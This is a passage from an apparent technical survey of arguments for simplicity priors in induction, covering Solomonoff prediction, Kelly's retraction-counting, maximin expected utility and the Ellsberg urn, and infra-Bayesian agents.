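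By this theorem, the prior that gives half its weight to a million-bit program yields the same predictor as fair coin tosses on some universal machine where that program has a one-bit code. Requiring a predictor to come from coin tosses on a universal machine thus excludes no predictor that an effective prior with positive weights can produce. The argument for Occam's razor then reduces to the claim that predictors built on the assumption of an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. Any Bayesian mixture over a countable list of hypotheses is reliable in this sense when the truth is on its list, whatever its weights. Sterkenburg concludes that effectiveness is the real assumption, and that the argument yields only what was put into it.

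This analysis doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, which concerns the size of the bounds and not just their existence. Changing the universal machine alters K(ν) by at most a constant, so weights such as 1/(k(k+1)) fail Hutter's test on every machine. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, and a suitable machine can reverse the ranking of any finite set of sources. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of two particular sources should have the larger weight.

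*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a later version of the representation theorem that further weakens the link with description length. The coin tosses don't have to be fair. Any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability produces the same set of predictors when combined with suitable universal machines. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of 100 ones has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and a program of ten zeros has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The longer program has far more weight, but the set of predictors is the same as with a fair coin.

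### No universal prior

The 2016 paper suggested that the assumption of effectiveness is better applied to prediction methods than to nature. Any method that people can use presumably has to be computable, while nature may have no reason to be. A predictor that did as well as every computable method would then be the best available, even in an uncomputable world.

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter examines whether such a predictor exists. A mixture of all computable predictors has the required guarantee, but the mixture isn't computable, by the diagonal argument, so people can't use it.

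Allowing lower semicomputable measures admits ξ, but an agent predicts with the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x), and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that this ratio is not lower semicomputable. If it were, a program could print ones until it confirmed that the predictor gave another one a probability above 1/2, then print a zero and start again. It would always get this confirmation, because otherwise it would print ones forever, and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The program's output would therefore be a computable sequence on which the predictor favoured the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts its ability to learn every such sequence.

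An agent can still approximate the ratio, but it has to decide when to stop and make a prediction. If it uses a computable stopping rule, its predictions are computable and fail on some computable sequence. An uncomputable rule would leave the method impossible to run on a computer.

Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method and, in the sense that matters for induction, no universal prior. This supports what the chapter calls the "Bayesian establishment view". On that view, rationality requires an agent to have coherent probabilities and to update them by Bayes' theorem, but doesn't determine the prior. The prior expresses assumptions about the world that suit some circumstances and not others. An inductive conclusion therefore has only a conditional justification: it is reasonable given those assumptions. (Sterkenburg notes that some philosophers dispute whether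 even this conditional justification succeeds.)

The chapter applies the same lesson to machine learning. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues reported that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's prior and hoped the prior's optimality might help explain why such networks generalise well. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but sees no reason for the networks to inherit any optimality from the prior. A practical compressor builds in a particular assumption about data, and researchers still have to find out which data it suits.

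### The choice of universal machine

Two objections older than Sterkenburg's are that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine and that no computer can calculate it. Defenders have an answer to each, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two answers conflict.

Suppose an agent has seen ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones", so the agent expects another zero. On a different universal machine, the second program is shorter and the agent expects a one. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour for things that are green until a certain time and blue afterwards.

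Defenders usually reply that the difference disappears with enough data. Universal priors dominate one another, so if a compiler between two machines takes 1,000 bits, the total log losses of their priors differ by at most about 1,000 bits. Each prior also gives probability one to the two priors' predictions eventually agreeing. To the other objection, that universal priors are incomputable, defenders reply that an agent can use a computable approximation, for example by limiting how long it searches for short programs.

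Neth points out that computable approximations may never come to agree. The convergence theorem applies only if both priors give positive probability to the same events. But every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences may differ between two approximations.

Two simple computable priors illustrate the difficulty. One agent is certain that the data are fair coin tosses. The other gives half its weight to fair coin tosses and half to an endless run of zeros. After 20 zeros, the second agent gives the next zero a probability above 0.999999, while the first still gives it 1/2. As the zeros continue, the second agent becomes almost certain that they will never end, but the first gives this a probability of zero. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that covers such cases. Under the theorem, an agent that gives positive probability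 to an event another agent rules out must also give positive probability to the two of them moving toward maximal disagreement.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to miss the same sequences would restore agreement, but it would also rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. One could also reply that the approximation is only a tool and that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior.

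Rathmanner and Hutter, writing before Neth, defend the choice of machine by appealing to naturalness. A machine with a long arbitrary string built into it would make that string look simple, but nobody would consider it a natural design. They count a machine as natural if a short program can simulate it on a reference machine. They admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that looking for the most natural one is "obviously a circular endeavor".

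Their more practical suggestion is to give the agent all existing scientific knowledge as its first data. An exact universal predictor would then have made most of the errors caused by an odd machine before it had to predict anything new. This is a reasonable answer for exact predictors, but shared knowledge doesn't guarantee agreement between computable ones, as Neth showed. The suggestion may not help agents that act, either. The dogmatic prior that fixed all of an agent's actions needed a compiler of only about ten extra bits, so a limit on compiler length would hardly exclude it.

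Rathmanner and Hutter also call Solomonoff's predictor a "gold standard". They compare it to perfect play in chess, which no computer can calculate by searching every game but which good programs approximate. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each chess position has one correct value to approximate, while Solomonoff's predictor has a version for each universal machine. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to one of these versions.

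### A defence without a prior

The philosopher Kevin Kelly also rejects the standard defences of simplicity, but replaces them with a worst-case argument. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he complains that these defences either assume what they should prove or prove too little.

One Bayesian defence of simplicity appears to treat simple and complex theories equally. Suppose a simple theory can be true in only one way and a complex theory in k ways. If an agent gives each theory a weight of 1/2 and divides the complex theory's share evenly among its versions, each version gets 1/(2k). If the data then rule out all but one of those versions, the simple theory becomes k times as probable as the complex one. Kelly replies that the agent could just as fairly have given equal weights to all k + 1 possibilities, which would remove the simple theory's advantage.

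A theorem from computational learning theory shows, without using a prior, that if an agent picks a short classification rule that fits enough data, the rule will probably make few errors on new cases. Kelly explains that this works because there are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit the data by luck. There are fewer than 2^101 rules of at most 100 bits. The same guarantee would hold for any other set of that size fixed in advance, even if all its rules were extremely long.

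Convergence in the long run doesn't favour simplicity either, since enough data will override almost any prior. Kelly therefore looks for a standard between indicating the truth immediately and merely reaching it eventually, and proposes reaching it with as few changes of mind as possible. Kelly compares this to a local resident who directs every lost driver to the same highway entrance, which is good advice for all of them even though the resident doesn't know where any of them live.

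### Counting effects that may appear late

Suppose an experiment will reveal a finite but unknown number of effects, each of which may take arbitrarily long to appear. The agent announces a total, may revise it at any time, and must eventually settle on the right one. A retraction means giving up an announced total. Kelly's version of Occam's razor is to announce only the number of effects seen so far.

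If the true total is n, this rule makes at most n retractions, and nature can force any other successful agent to make at least n. While no effects appear, the agent must eventually announce zero, because otherwise it would never settle on the truth if the total were zero. Nature then reveals one effect, waits until the agent announces one, reveals another, and so on up to n.

An agent that guesses ahead can do worse. In the following case, the bold agent announces three after seeing two effects.

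| Days | Effects seen | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–39 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40–199 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 200–399 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 400 onward | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Retractions | | 3 | 4 |

The bold agent must eventually return to the answer of two effects, because otherwise it would never find the truth if no third effect came. Nature waits until it does, then reveals the third. If the third effect had appeared on day 100, the bold agent would have made two retractions and the cautious one three. The argument for caution is therefore a worst-case argument in Wald's sense, with nature responding to the agent's rule.

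Kelly counts retractions from each moment onward as well as from the start. Otherwise, an agent that happened to miss one effect, and so avoided a retraction, could make a bold guess later and still match the cautious agent's total. The same reasoning supports suspending judgment. If there are two kinds of effect and the agent knows only that another one is coming, guessing its kind risks an unnecessary retraction. Moving from suspended judgment to a definite answer does not count as a retraction, since the agent withdraws no earlier answer.

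An ordinary minimax comparison would not separate these agents, because the number of effects has no upper limit and so every successful agent has an unlimited number of retractions in its worst case. Kelly instead compares worst cases among worlds with the same number of effects. This amounts to allowing an agent n retractions when there are n effects. Unlike the allowances for regret in coding, this one isn't a free choice, because nature can force n retractions.

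### Random methods and noisy data

Tossing a coin lowered the worst-case risk in several of the earlier games, so a randomised method might also make fewer retractions. In 2010, Kelly and the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson extended the argument to randomised methods and found that Occam's razor is still efficient in terms of expected retractions.

The counting example shows why randomizing doesn't help the agent. Nature can wait until the agent has at least a 99% chance of announcing zero, reveal an effect, and then wait until the agent has at least a 99% chance of announcing one. The agent then has at least a 98% chance of making both announcements, with a retraction between them. Repeating this for n effects forces at least 0.98n expected retractions. By waiting for higher probabilities, nature can bring this minimum as close to n as it likes.

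Noisy observations rarely refute a theory outright, so for statistical data Kelly counts a retraction when a method probably gives one answer at some sample size and probably gives another at a larger one. The 2005 paper uses the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter, to decide which of two means are exactly zero. The true values are 0.05 and 0.005. The method begins to favour two zero means at around 200 observations, switches to one nonzero mean at around 30,000, and switches to two when the sample reaches the millions. Small effects act like effects that appear late because they take more data to detect, and the method moves from simpler to more complex answers without an unnecessary retraction.

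### Why retractions, and whose simplicity?

Kelly cares about retractions because scientific institutions penalise them and because they are connected to verification. A claim is verifiable if an agent can answer "no" until proof arrives and then change to "yes", which takes at most one retraction. If verifiability matters, Kelly argues, then so does being one retraction away from it, and so on for any number. The second argument gives some reason to avoid retractions, but no way to weigh them against other considerations. A scientist who gained a lot from being early might accept an extra retraction. The count also doesn't apply to an agent that only reports probabilities, such as a predictor under log loss.

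The conclusion also holds under at least one other loss, the number of days an agent spends announcing a wrong total. After two effects, if two is the right total, the cautious agent makes no further errors, while an agent that announces three makes at least one. If the total is higher, nature can delay the next effect and keep either agent wrong for any number of days.

Defining simplicity is a larger difficulty for anyone who wants to justify short programs. Kelly defines it by what data can rule out. Two effects are simpler than three because, if there are only two, no finite record will ever exclude a third. This definition has a clear advantage over program length, because translating the data from "green" to "grue" doesn't change what they exclude, so the same answer stays simpler.

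But the ranking depends on the question. If a scientist asks whether an exact law holds, the law is the simpler answer, even if its shortest program has a million bits, because data that agree with the law never exclude a later exception. If the question is which computable sequence nature is producing, the definition ranks neither of any two candidates as simpler, because the two differ at some step, and data from that step will rule out at least one. Kelly accepts this consequence and says that Occam's razor is not a good idea for inferring arbitrary computable functions, which is the problem Solomonoff designed the simplicity prior to solve.

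Kelly's argument doesn't determine a prior for the counting problem either. Suppose there are at most two effects, and each has a 1/2 chance of appearing on any day until it does. A Bayesian agent announces a total when that total's probability exceeds 1/2, and otherwise suspends judgment.

| Prior on 0, 1 and 2 effects | Before any data | After one quiet day | After two quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|
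| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Suspends judgment | Announces 0 | Announces 0 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | Announces 1 | Announces 1 | Announces 0 |

The agent in the second row retracts unnecessarily. The agent in the first row never announces more effects than it has seen, so it is as efficient as Kelly's rule, although its prior gives more weight to one effect than to none. Counting retractions rules out strong bets on unseen effects, but it allows many priors, including some that don't decrease with complexity.

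### Every prior has an ordering

Another argument assumes nothing about the world. A prior's weights over an infinite list of hypotheses must approach zero, so if an agent ranks the hypotheses by weight, every prior must eventually favour those near the top over those further down. Someone who calls the hypotheses near the top "simple" can then say that every prior obeys Occam's razor.

This is much weaker than a preference for short programs, because the ranking comes from the prior itself and can put a million-bit program first. If the weighting has a short program, Hutter's inequality implies that any hypothesis with a large weight has one too. But a hypothesis with a short program need not get a large weight. A short program can define a weighting that puts "zeros forever" in position 2^1000 and gives it almost no weight, although few hypotheses have shorter descriptions.

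## Infra-Bayesianism and worst cases inside hypotheses, from 2020

Each hypothesis in a simplicity prior gives an exact probability to everything the agent might observe. An agent can also use hypotheses that leave some probabilities open, and assume the worst about those. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, two AI alignment theorists, have developed this approach since 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism. Their agent has both a prior and an adversary, so the adversary might justify choosing one prior over another.

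### Maximin over a set of priors

The agent's decision rule comes from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived it from axioms about preferences. The agent has a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions over the states of nature. It values an act f at

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

and picks the act with the highest value. This is maximin expected utility. If C contains every distribution, the rule is Wald's, with utilities in place of losses. If C contains only one, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

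Most of the axioms are standard. The agent can rank any two acts, for example, and never ranks an act below another that is no better in any state. Two axioms do the special work:

- Certainty independence: if the agent prefers one act to another, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

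An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed convex set C represent them by the formula above. The preferences determine C uniquely unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

The proof uses a separating hyperplane, as Wald's theorems did. An act is a list of utilities, one for each state, and I(a) is the sure utility that the agent considers as good as the list a. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(a + b) is at least I(a) + I(b). The lists that the agent values above 1 form a convex set. For any list b with a positive value, a second convex set consists of the lists that nowhere exceed 1, the lists that nowhere exceed b/I(b), and all mixtures of these. The two sets don't overlap, so a hyperplane separates them, and its coefficients form a probability distribution. Under this distribution, b averages exactly I(b), and every other list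 a averages at least I(a). C consists of these distributions for every b, along with all their mixtures and the limits of those mixtures.

Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that if C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem, the axioms imply Wald's minimax criterion. But every nonempty closed convex set satisfies the axioms, so they don't determine which distributions belong in C.

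### Ellsberg's urn

An earlier version of the article, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), begins with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 objection to expected utility. It uses his two-urn puzzle, but the one-urn version is easier to calculate.

The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random. The probability of black, p, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

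| Bet | Probability of winning | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | p | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − p | 1/3 |

Between a bet on red and a bet on black, a maximin agent picks red. Between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", it picks "black or yellow". Many people make the same choices. Each choice is Bayes-optimal under some prior, but no single prior strictly favours both. Red is better than black only if p, the probability of black, is below 1/3, and "black or yellow" is better than "red or yellow" only if p is above 1/3.

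The urn also shows why certainty independence covers only sure outcomes. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to replace its bet with a bet on yellow. If its original bet was on red, its probability of winning could be as low as 1/6, since there may be no yellow balls. If its original bet was on black, it wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The agent prefers red to black, but it prefers the black-yellow mixture to the red-yellow mixture, because black and yellow hedge each other. The usual independence axiom rules out this reversal.

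*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for an agent with a set of priors. An act is "objectively" at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. It is "subjectively" at least as good if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high. Neither red nor black is objectively better, so maximin's ranking of them does not hold under every prior.

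These choices may seem to conflict with the complete class theorem, according to which every admissible rule is optimal under some prior. To check, suppose a fair coin decides which pair of bets the agent will face, and the agent plans its choices before the toss.

| Choice from the first pair | Choice from the second pair | Probability of winning | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Black or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
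| Black | Red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red | Red or yellow | 2/3 − p/2 | 1/3 |
| Black | Black or yellow | 1/3 + p/2 | 1/3 |

The prior with p = 1/3 is least favourable, because every plan then wins with probability 1/2 and any other value of p would let the agent do better. If p were 1/6, for example, the third plan would win with probability 7/12. The Ellsberg choices therefore form a Bayes plan for p = 1/3, as the theorem requires, although they tie with the other three plans, which the theorem allows.

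A conflict does arise if the agent evaluates each choice separately and some bets carry a fee. Suppose betting on red, or on black or yellow, costs 1% of the prize, while the other two bets are free. The agent pays each time, because this raises its worst case by almost a third of the prize. Its expected payoff is then 0.49 prizes, whatever the urn contains. The second plan in the table costs nothing and yields 0.50, so it dominates. An agent that applies maximin once, to the complete plan, would not pay the fee, so maximin applied this way agrees with the complete class theorem. But the agent then needs a way to stick to the plan after the coin lands.

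### An agent smaller than its world

Gilboa and Schmeidler used sets of priors because people may know too little to form a single one. Kosoy and Appel gave a different reason in their founding post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, published under their forum names, Vanessa and Diffractor. They observe that the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents that are more complex. Predicting such a world exactly takes more computation than the agent has, so the true environment can't be among its usable hypotheses. Guarantees that require a realizable problem therefore don't apply.

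Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe one property of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" corresponds to the credal set of all distributions with that property. It would still be true if the remaining bits came from a process far too complex for the agent to simulate.

For an agent that acts, a hypothesis is a set of environments, and the agent values a policy by its expected utility in the worst of them. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks that environment "Murphy". The name describes the minimum over environments, and the agent needn't believe that anyone opposes it. If nothing opposes the agent, it gets at least this worst-case expected utility, and usually more.

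### A prior across hypotheses

The agent has many hypotheses of this kind, and it gives them weights as a Bayesian would. If hypothesis i is a set Hᵢ with weight wᵢ, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ wᵢ · (min over e in Hᵢ of the expected utility of π in e)

Chance decides between the hypotheses, and Murphy chooses within each one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call this a classical mixture. In the alternative, a Knightian mixture, the agent merges the sets and Murphy can choose from any of them. (Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when nobody has grounds for assigning a probability.)

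For the urn, the agent might have one hypothesis that leaves the proportion of black balls open and another in which exactly 50 balls are black. A bet on black is worth 0 under the vague hypothesis and 5/9 under the precise one. If the precise hypothesis has weight w, the bet is worth 5w/9 overall, so the agent bets on black instead of red once w exceeds 0.6. It would always bet on red if it used a Knightian mixture of the two hypotheses.

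The difference matters most for hypotheses that contain disasters. Suppose a meteor might destroy everything. The agent can work, which is worthless if the meteor comes, or say goodbye to its friends, which still has some value. The utilities below are invented for illustration.

| | No meteor | Meteor | Murphy picks the world | 95% no meteor, 5% meteor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
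| Say goodbye | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

If Murphy picks the world, the agent spends its time on goodbyes, but if the hypotheses are weighted, it keeps working. If the meteor made every action worthless, that hypothesis would lower every action's value by the same amount, so it would not affect the choice. A discussion below Diffractor and Vanessa's post makes this point with a similar meteor example. Environments that never give any reward made plain maximin useless for choosing a policy, but they don't affect the choice either if they have their own small weight.

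Murphy picks one member from each hypothesis, and the agent averages them using its own weights. The whole mixture can be described as a single set of such averages, but Murphy still doesn't choose the weights. If Murphy could choose them too, the result would be the Knightian mixture, which has no prior across hypotheses.

### An update that keeps the plan

A Bayesian updates a hypothesis by conditioning it on what happened. The obvious way to extend this to a set of distributions, conditioning each one separately, ignores how probable each distribution made the observation. If one gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the update keeps both without recording that the first made it 50 times as probable.

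Statisticians have proposed several rules for updating sets of probabilities. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that under two of them, including the generalised Bayes rule, an agent that starts out completely ignorant can't learn from any evidence. It also shows that the same observation can make the agent's probabilities more precise under one rule and less precise under another.

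Separate conditioning can also lead an agent to abandon a good plan. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". Murphy picks one of two possible environments.

- COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

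| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Always saying "tails" has the best worst case of any policy that doesn't randomise. If the coin lands heads, conditioning each environment separately leaves both in the set, because both gave heads a probability of 1/2. Each answer then earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to stick to its plan.

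The agent no longer counts what it would have earned on tails, which was an expected 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it adds these amounts back, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so it says "tails".

To keep track of these amounts, infra-Bayesianism replaces each probability distribution with a pair (m, b). The measure m works like a distribution, except that its total need not be one, and the offset b is a number that is zero or more. The pair values a reward function f at m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of f over all histories, weighted by m. An infradistribution is a suitable set of such pairs, and its lower expectation is

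E(f) = min over (m, b) in the set of [m(f) + b]

A credal set is the special case in which every m is a probability distribution and every b is zero. Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let g be the reward that its plan would have earned if L had not happened. The update changes each pair as follows:

- m keeps only the histories in which L happened, without rescaling them.
- b increases by the value that m gave to g on the histories in which L did not happen.

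After the update, the value of earning f from now on is the lowest total of m's value for f on L, m's value for g outside L, and the old offset. Before the observation, this was exactly the value of a plan that earns f if L happens and g otherwise. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options as it did when it made the plan, provided that it remembers g. The last step rescales the values so that a reward of 0 is worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect the ranking. Writing E(f, g) for the value of earning f if L happens and g otherwise, the new value of f is

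(E(f, g) − E(0, g)) / (E(1, g) − E(0, g))

For a single probability distribution, this is the ordinary conditional expectation. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with publishing an equivalent rule in 1993, and considers the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism to be its combination of imprecise probabilities with reinforcement learning theory.

The rule also resolves the urn problem. Suppose the agent planned to bet on black from the first pair and on red or yellow from the second, and the coin selects the first pair. Including the carried-over value but before rescaling, black is worth 1/2 and red 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. If it had planned to bet on black or yellow from the second pair, red would be worth 1/2 and black 1/3.

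The formula also implies that each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by its own value of E(1, g) − E(0, g), instead of by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. This factor depends on g, and therefore on the agent's goals and plans, so two agents with different goals can start with the same weights, see the same evidence, and end up with different weights. As with a least favourable prior, it is hard to read such weights purely as opinions about the world.

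### The charge of pessimism

One commenter on the founding post objected that worst cases can be arbitrarily far from average ones. In the worst case, a person has a stroke within seconds, but nobody plans on that basis. Kosoy replied that the agent doesn't either, because it has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can limit the probability of a stroke. On this account, the agent would learn that this hypothesis holds and act on it, and would assume the worst only about things it can't know.

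Suppose an agent can bet on a sequence whose even-numbered bits come from a fair coin and whose odd-numbered bits come from a second agent with a slight preference for ones. Under a hypothesis that leaves the odd bits open, the first agent should not bet on them. But if a more informative hypothesis, in which the second agent produces more ones than zeros, has enough weight, the first agent can make a few small bets and continue if they pay off. For some repeated choices, Kosoy (2024) proves limits on the agent's regret in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*.

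This reply to the charge of pessimism works only if the prior gives enough weight to informative hypotheses. The properties on the agent's list determine what it can know, and their weights determine how soon it acts on them. In the urn, the precise hypothesis needed a weight above 0.6 before the agent would bet on black. Learning also takes time, so an agent that faces a possible stroke in the next few seconds must rely on its starting weights. Because the reply depends on a good prior, it can't also be the argument for that prior.

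Another critic accepted that ignorance usually makes outcomes worse, but saw no reason to expect the worst possible ones. An agent that guesses on a quiz with five options per question gets about 20% right. If Murphy picks the correct answers and knows what the agent will say, the agent gets none right. It could guarantee an expected 20% by guessing at random, but only if Murphy can't predict its guesses. Diffractor and Vanessa consider deterministic policies partly because they don't want to assume that the agent has a source of randomness hidden from its environment.

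A third reader asked why the agent should use the worst case, since other rules might also handle hypotheses without probabilities. Kosoy answered that the aim is to ensure that, for suitable classes of hypotheses, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the utility that a hypothesis guarantees whenever that hypothesis is true. Assuming the best about what a hypothesis leaves open ensures nothing comparable. This is a good reason to use the worst case for someone who wants guarantees, but it doesn't show that everyone should want them.

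Kosoy has also suggested a possible argument for maximin based on learning. A decision rule is learnable if, for a certain natural class of hypotheses, a single policy can do almost as well in the long run as if the agent had known from the start which hypothesis held. Maximin is learnable, and so are Hurwicz's weighted averages of the best and worst cases. Rules that treat nature as a helper, and so never value a set of possibilities less when it grows, also seem to be learnable. Many other rules aren't, including some that add two worst cases computed for different rewards. Kosoy left open whether any further rules are learnable. If none are, learnability would justify something close to maximin without assuming an aversion to uncertainty.

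### Missing probability as ignorance

Universal mixtures lose some probability when programs stop producing output, and this missing probability is something like Murphy's share. For an agent such as AIXI, it is usually read as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death, and propose treating it as ignorance instead.

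Wyeth and Hutter interpret a semimeasure ν as a credal set that contains every probability measure p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for all events A. If ν gives a history a probability of 0.5 and its two continuations 0.2 each, the remaining 0.1 can be split between the continuations in any proportion. They value policies with the Choquet integral, a kind of expectation for non-additive probabilities. For bounded utilities, this integral equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, so the agent follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

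If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation is to earn nothing ever again. This has the same value as death, so the two readings give AIXI the same value function. With other rewards, the value functions can differ. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent picks action 1 or 2 at each step and earns that many points, with the points at step t discounted by 2^(−t). Each use of action 2 has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If ending means death, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. But if the missing probability represents ignorance and every reward must be 1 or 2, the worst continuation still earns 1 point per step. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, while always choosing 1 is still worth 1, so the agent prefers action 2.

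Under the ignorance reading, a computer can approximate the value of the best policy from below if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and can itself be approximated from below. This can fail under the death interpretation, for example when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless say that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't alone justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute it. Their universal mixture uses the weights 2^(−K) by convention, as an explicit penalty on complexity, so the worst case applies only to the probability left over after those weights are set.

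### Other decision rules as maximin

Kosoy has shown that an agent can imitate Hurwicz's criterion with maximin by changing its credal set. Let Θ be the original set and let t be the weight on the worst case. The Hurwicz agent scores an action a by

t · (lowest expected utility of a in Θ) + (1 − t) · (highest expected utility of a in Θ)

Let a* be the action with the highest score, and let μ* be the distribution in Θ that is best for a*. The new set Θₜ consists of all the mixtures tμ + (1 − t)μ*, with μ in Θ. Under maximin with this new set, the value of any action a is

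t · (lowest expected utility of a in Θ) + (1 − t) · (expected utility of a under μ*)

This can't exceed a's Hurwicz score, since μ* may not be the best distribution for a. For a* the two are equal. So a* is a best choice under Θₜ, and any other best choice must also have the highest Hurwicz score.

To specify μ*, a program needs the original set, the utility function, t and an instruction to find the best case for the chosen action. This adds little description length if the utility function has a short description and t is not too small, so a simplicity prior turns into another simplicity prior. If the utility function is complicated, Kosoy says, the new prior is rather biased. Li and Vitányi's proof also relied on a short search instruction, which found an algorithm's slowest input.

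The urn shows another drawback of the reduction, which reproduces each decision by tailoring the agent's beliefs to that decision. With t = 0.4, a Hurwicz agent offered red or black scores red at 1/3 and black at 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so it picks black. Since μ* has 60 black balls, the probability of black in the new set ranges from 0.4 to 2/3. Offered the other pair, the agent prefers red or yellow, for which the best case is no black balls. The probability of black in this second set ranges from 0 to about 0.27. The two sets have no distribution in common, although the agent has learned nothing between the two offers.

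Minimax regret also reduces to maximin if the agent's hypotheses may depend on its utility function. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy in environment e earns Vₑ. If the agent adds an offset of 1 − Vₑ to each policy's value in e, the result is one minus the policy's regret. Maximising the lowest such value across environments therefore minimises the highest regret. The choice between loss and regret, which was central to Savage's criticism of Wald, becomes a choice of offsets.

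Kosoy also reports an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, for almost any kind of guarantee there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose optimal policy achieves the strongest possible version of that guarantee. This flexibility is useful to a designer who knows which guarantee to ask for, but it has the same drawback as the allowances in coding, where every positive prior was minimax for some choice of allowances.

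### Does the adversary favour simplicity?

Kosoy's main argument for simplicity weights starts from a problem with the usual defense of Solomonoff's predictor, which is that we live in a simple universe. The predictor is uncomputable, so a simple, computable universe can't contain it. Such a universe might contain a version with limited computing power, but justifying that version requires assuming that the universe is simple and takes little compute to simulate, which Kosoy considers false. An infra-Bayesian agent with limited computing power and a simplicity prior needs only the assumption that the universe has some simple properties that take little compute and that the agent can exploit.

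This assumption is much weaker, and it fits a small agent in a large world. But it is still an assumption about the world. Like the guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor, it supports giving some weight to simple properties but does not determine how much.

Wald's separation argument suggests that the adversary can't fill this gap. Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses, and list the utility that each policy guarantees under each one. If the agent chooses between two policies by tossing a coin that Murphy can't see, its guarantee under each hypothesis is at least the average of theirs, because Murphy must choose one environment for both. The lists that the agent can match or exceed therefore form a convex set, and a hyperplane again supplies weights. A policy is optimal for some weights if no other policy has a higher guarantee under every hypothesis. Diffractor and Vanessa also announce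 a complete class theorem for their full setting. At least in the finite case, the proof doesn't use description length, and neither did Wald's.

The weights can also determine everything the agent does. Suppose each hypothesis gives a reward of 1 for a different series of actions and 0 for anything else. Following the ith series then has value wᵢ, so the agent follows the series with the largest weight. Murphy has no choice to make, because each hypothesis contains a single environment. The dogmatic priors that controlled AIXI work in the same way, and an infra-Bayesian agent with such a prior is no better protected than AIXI.

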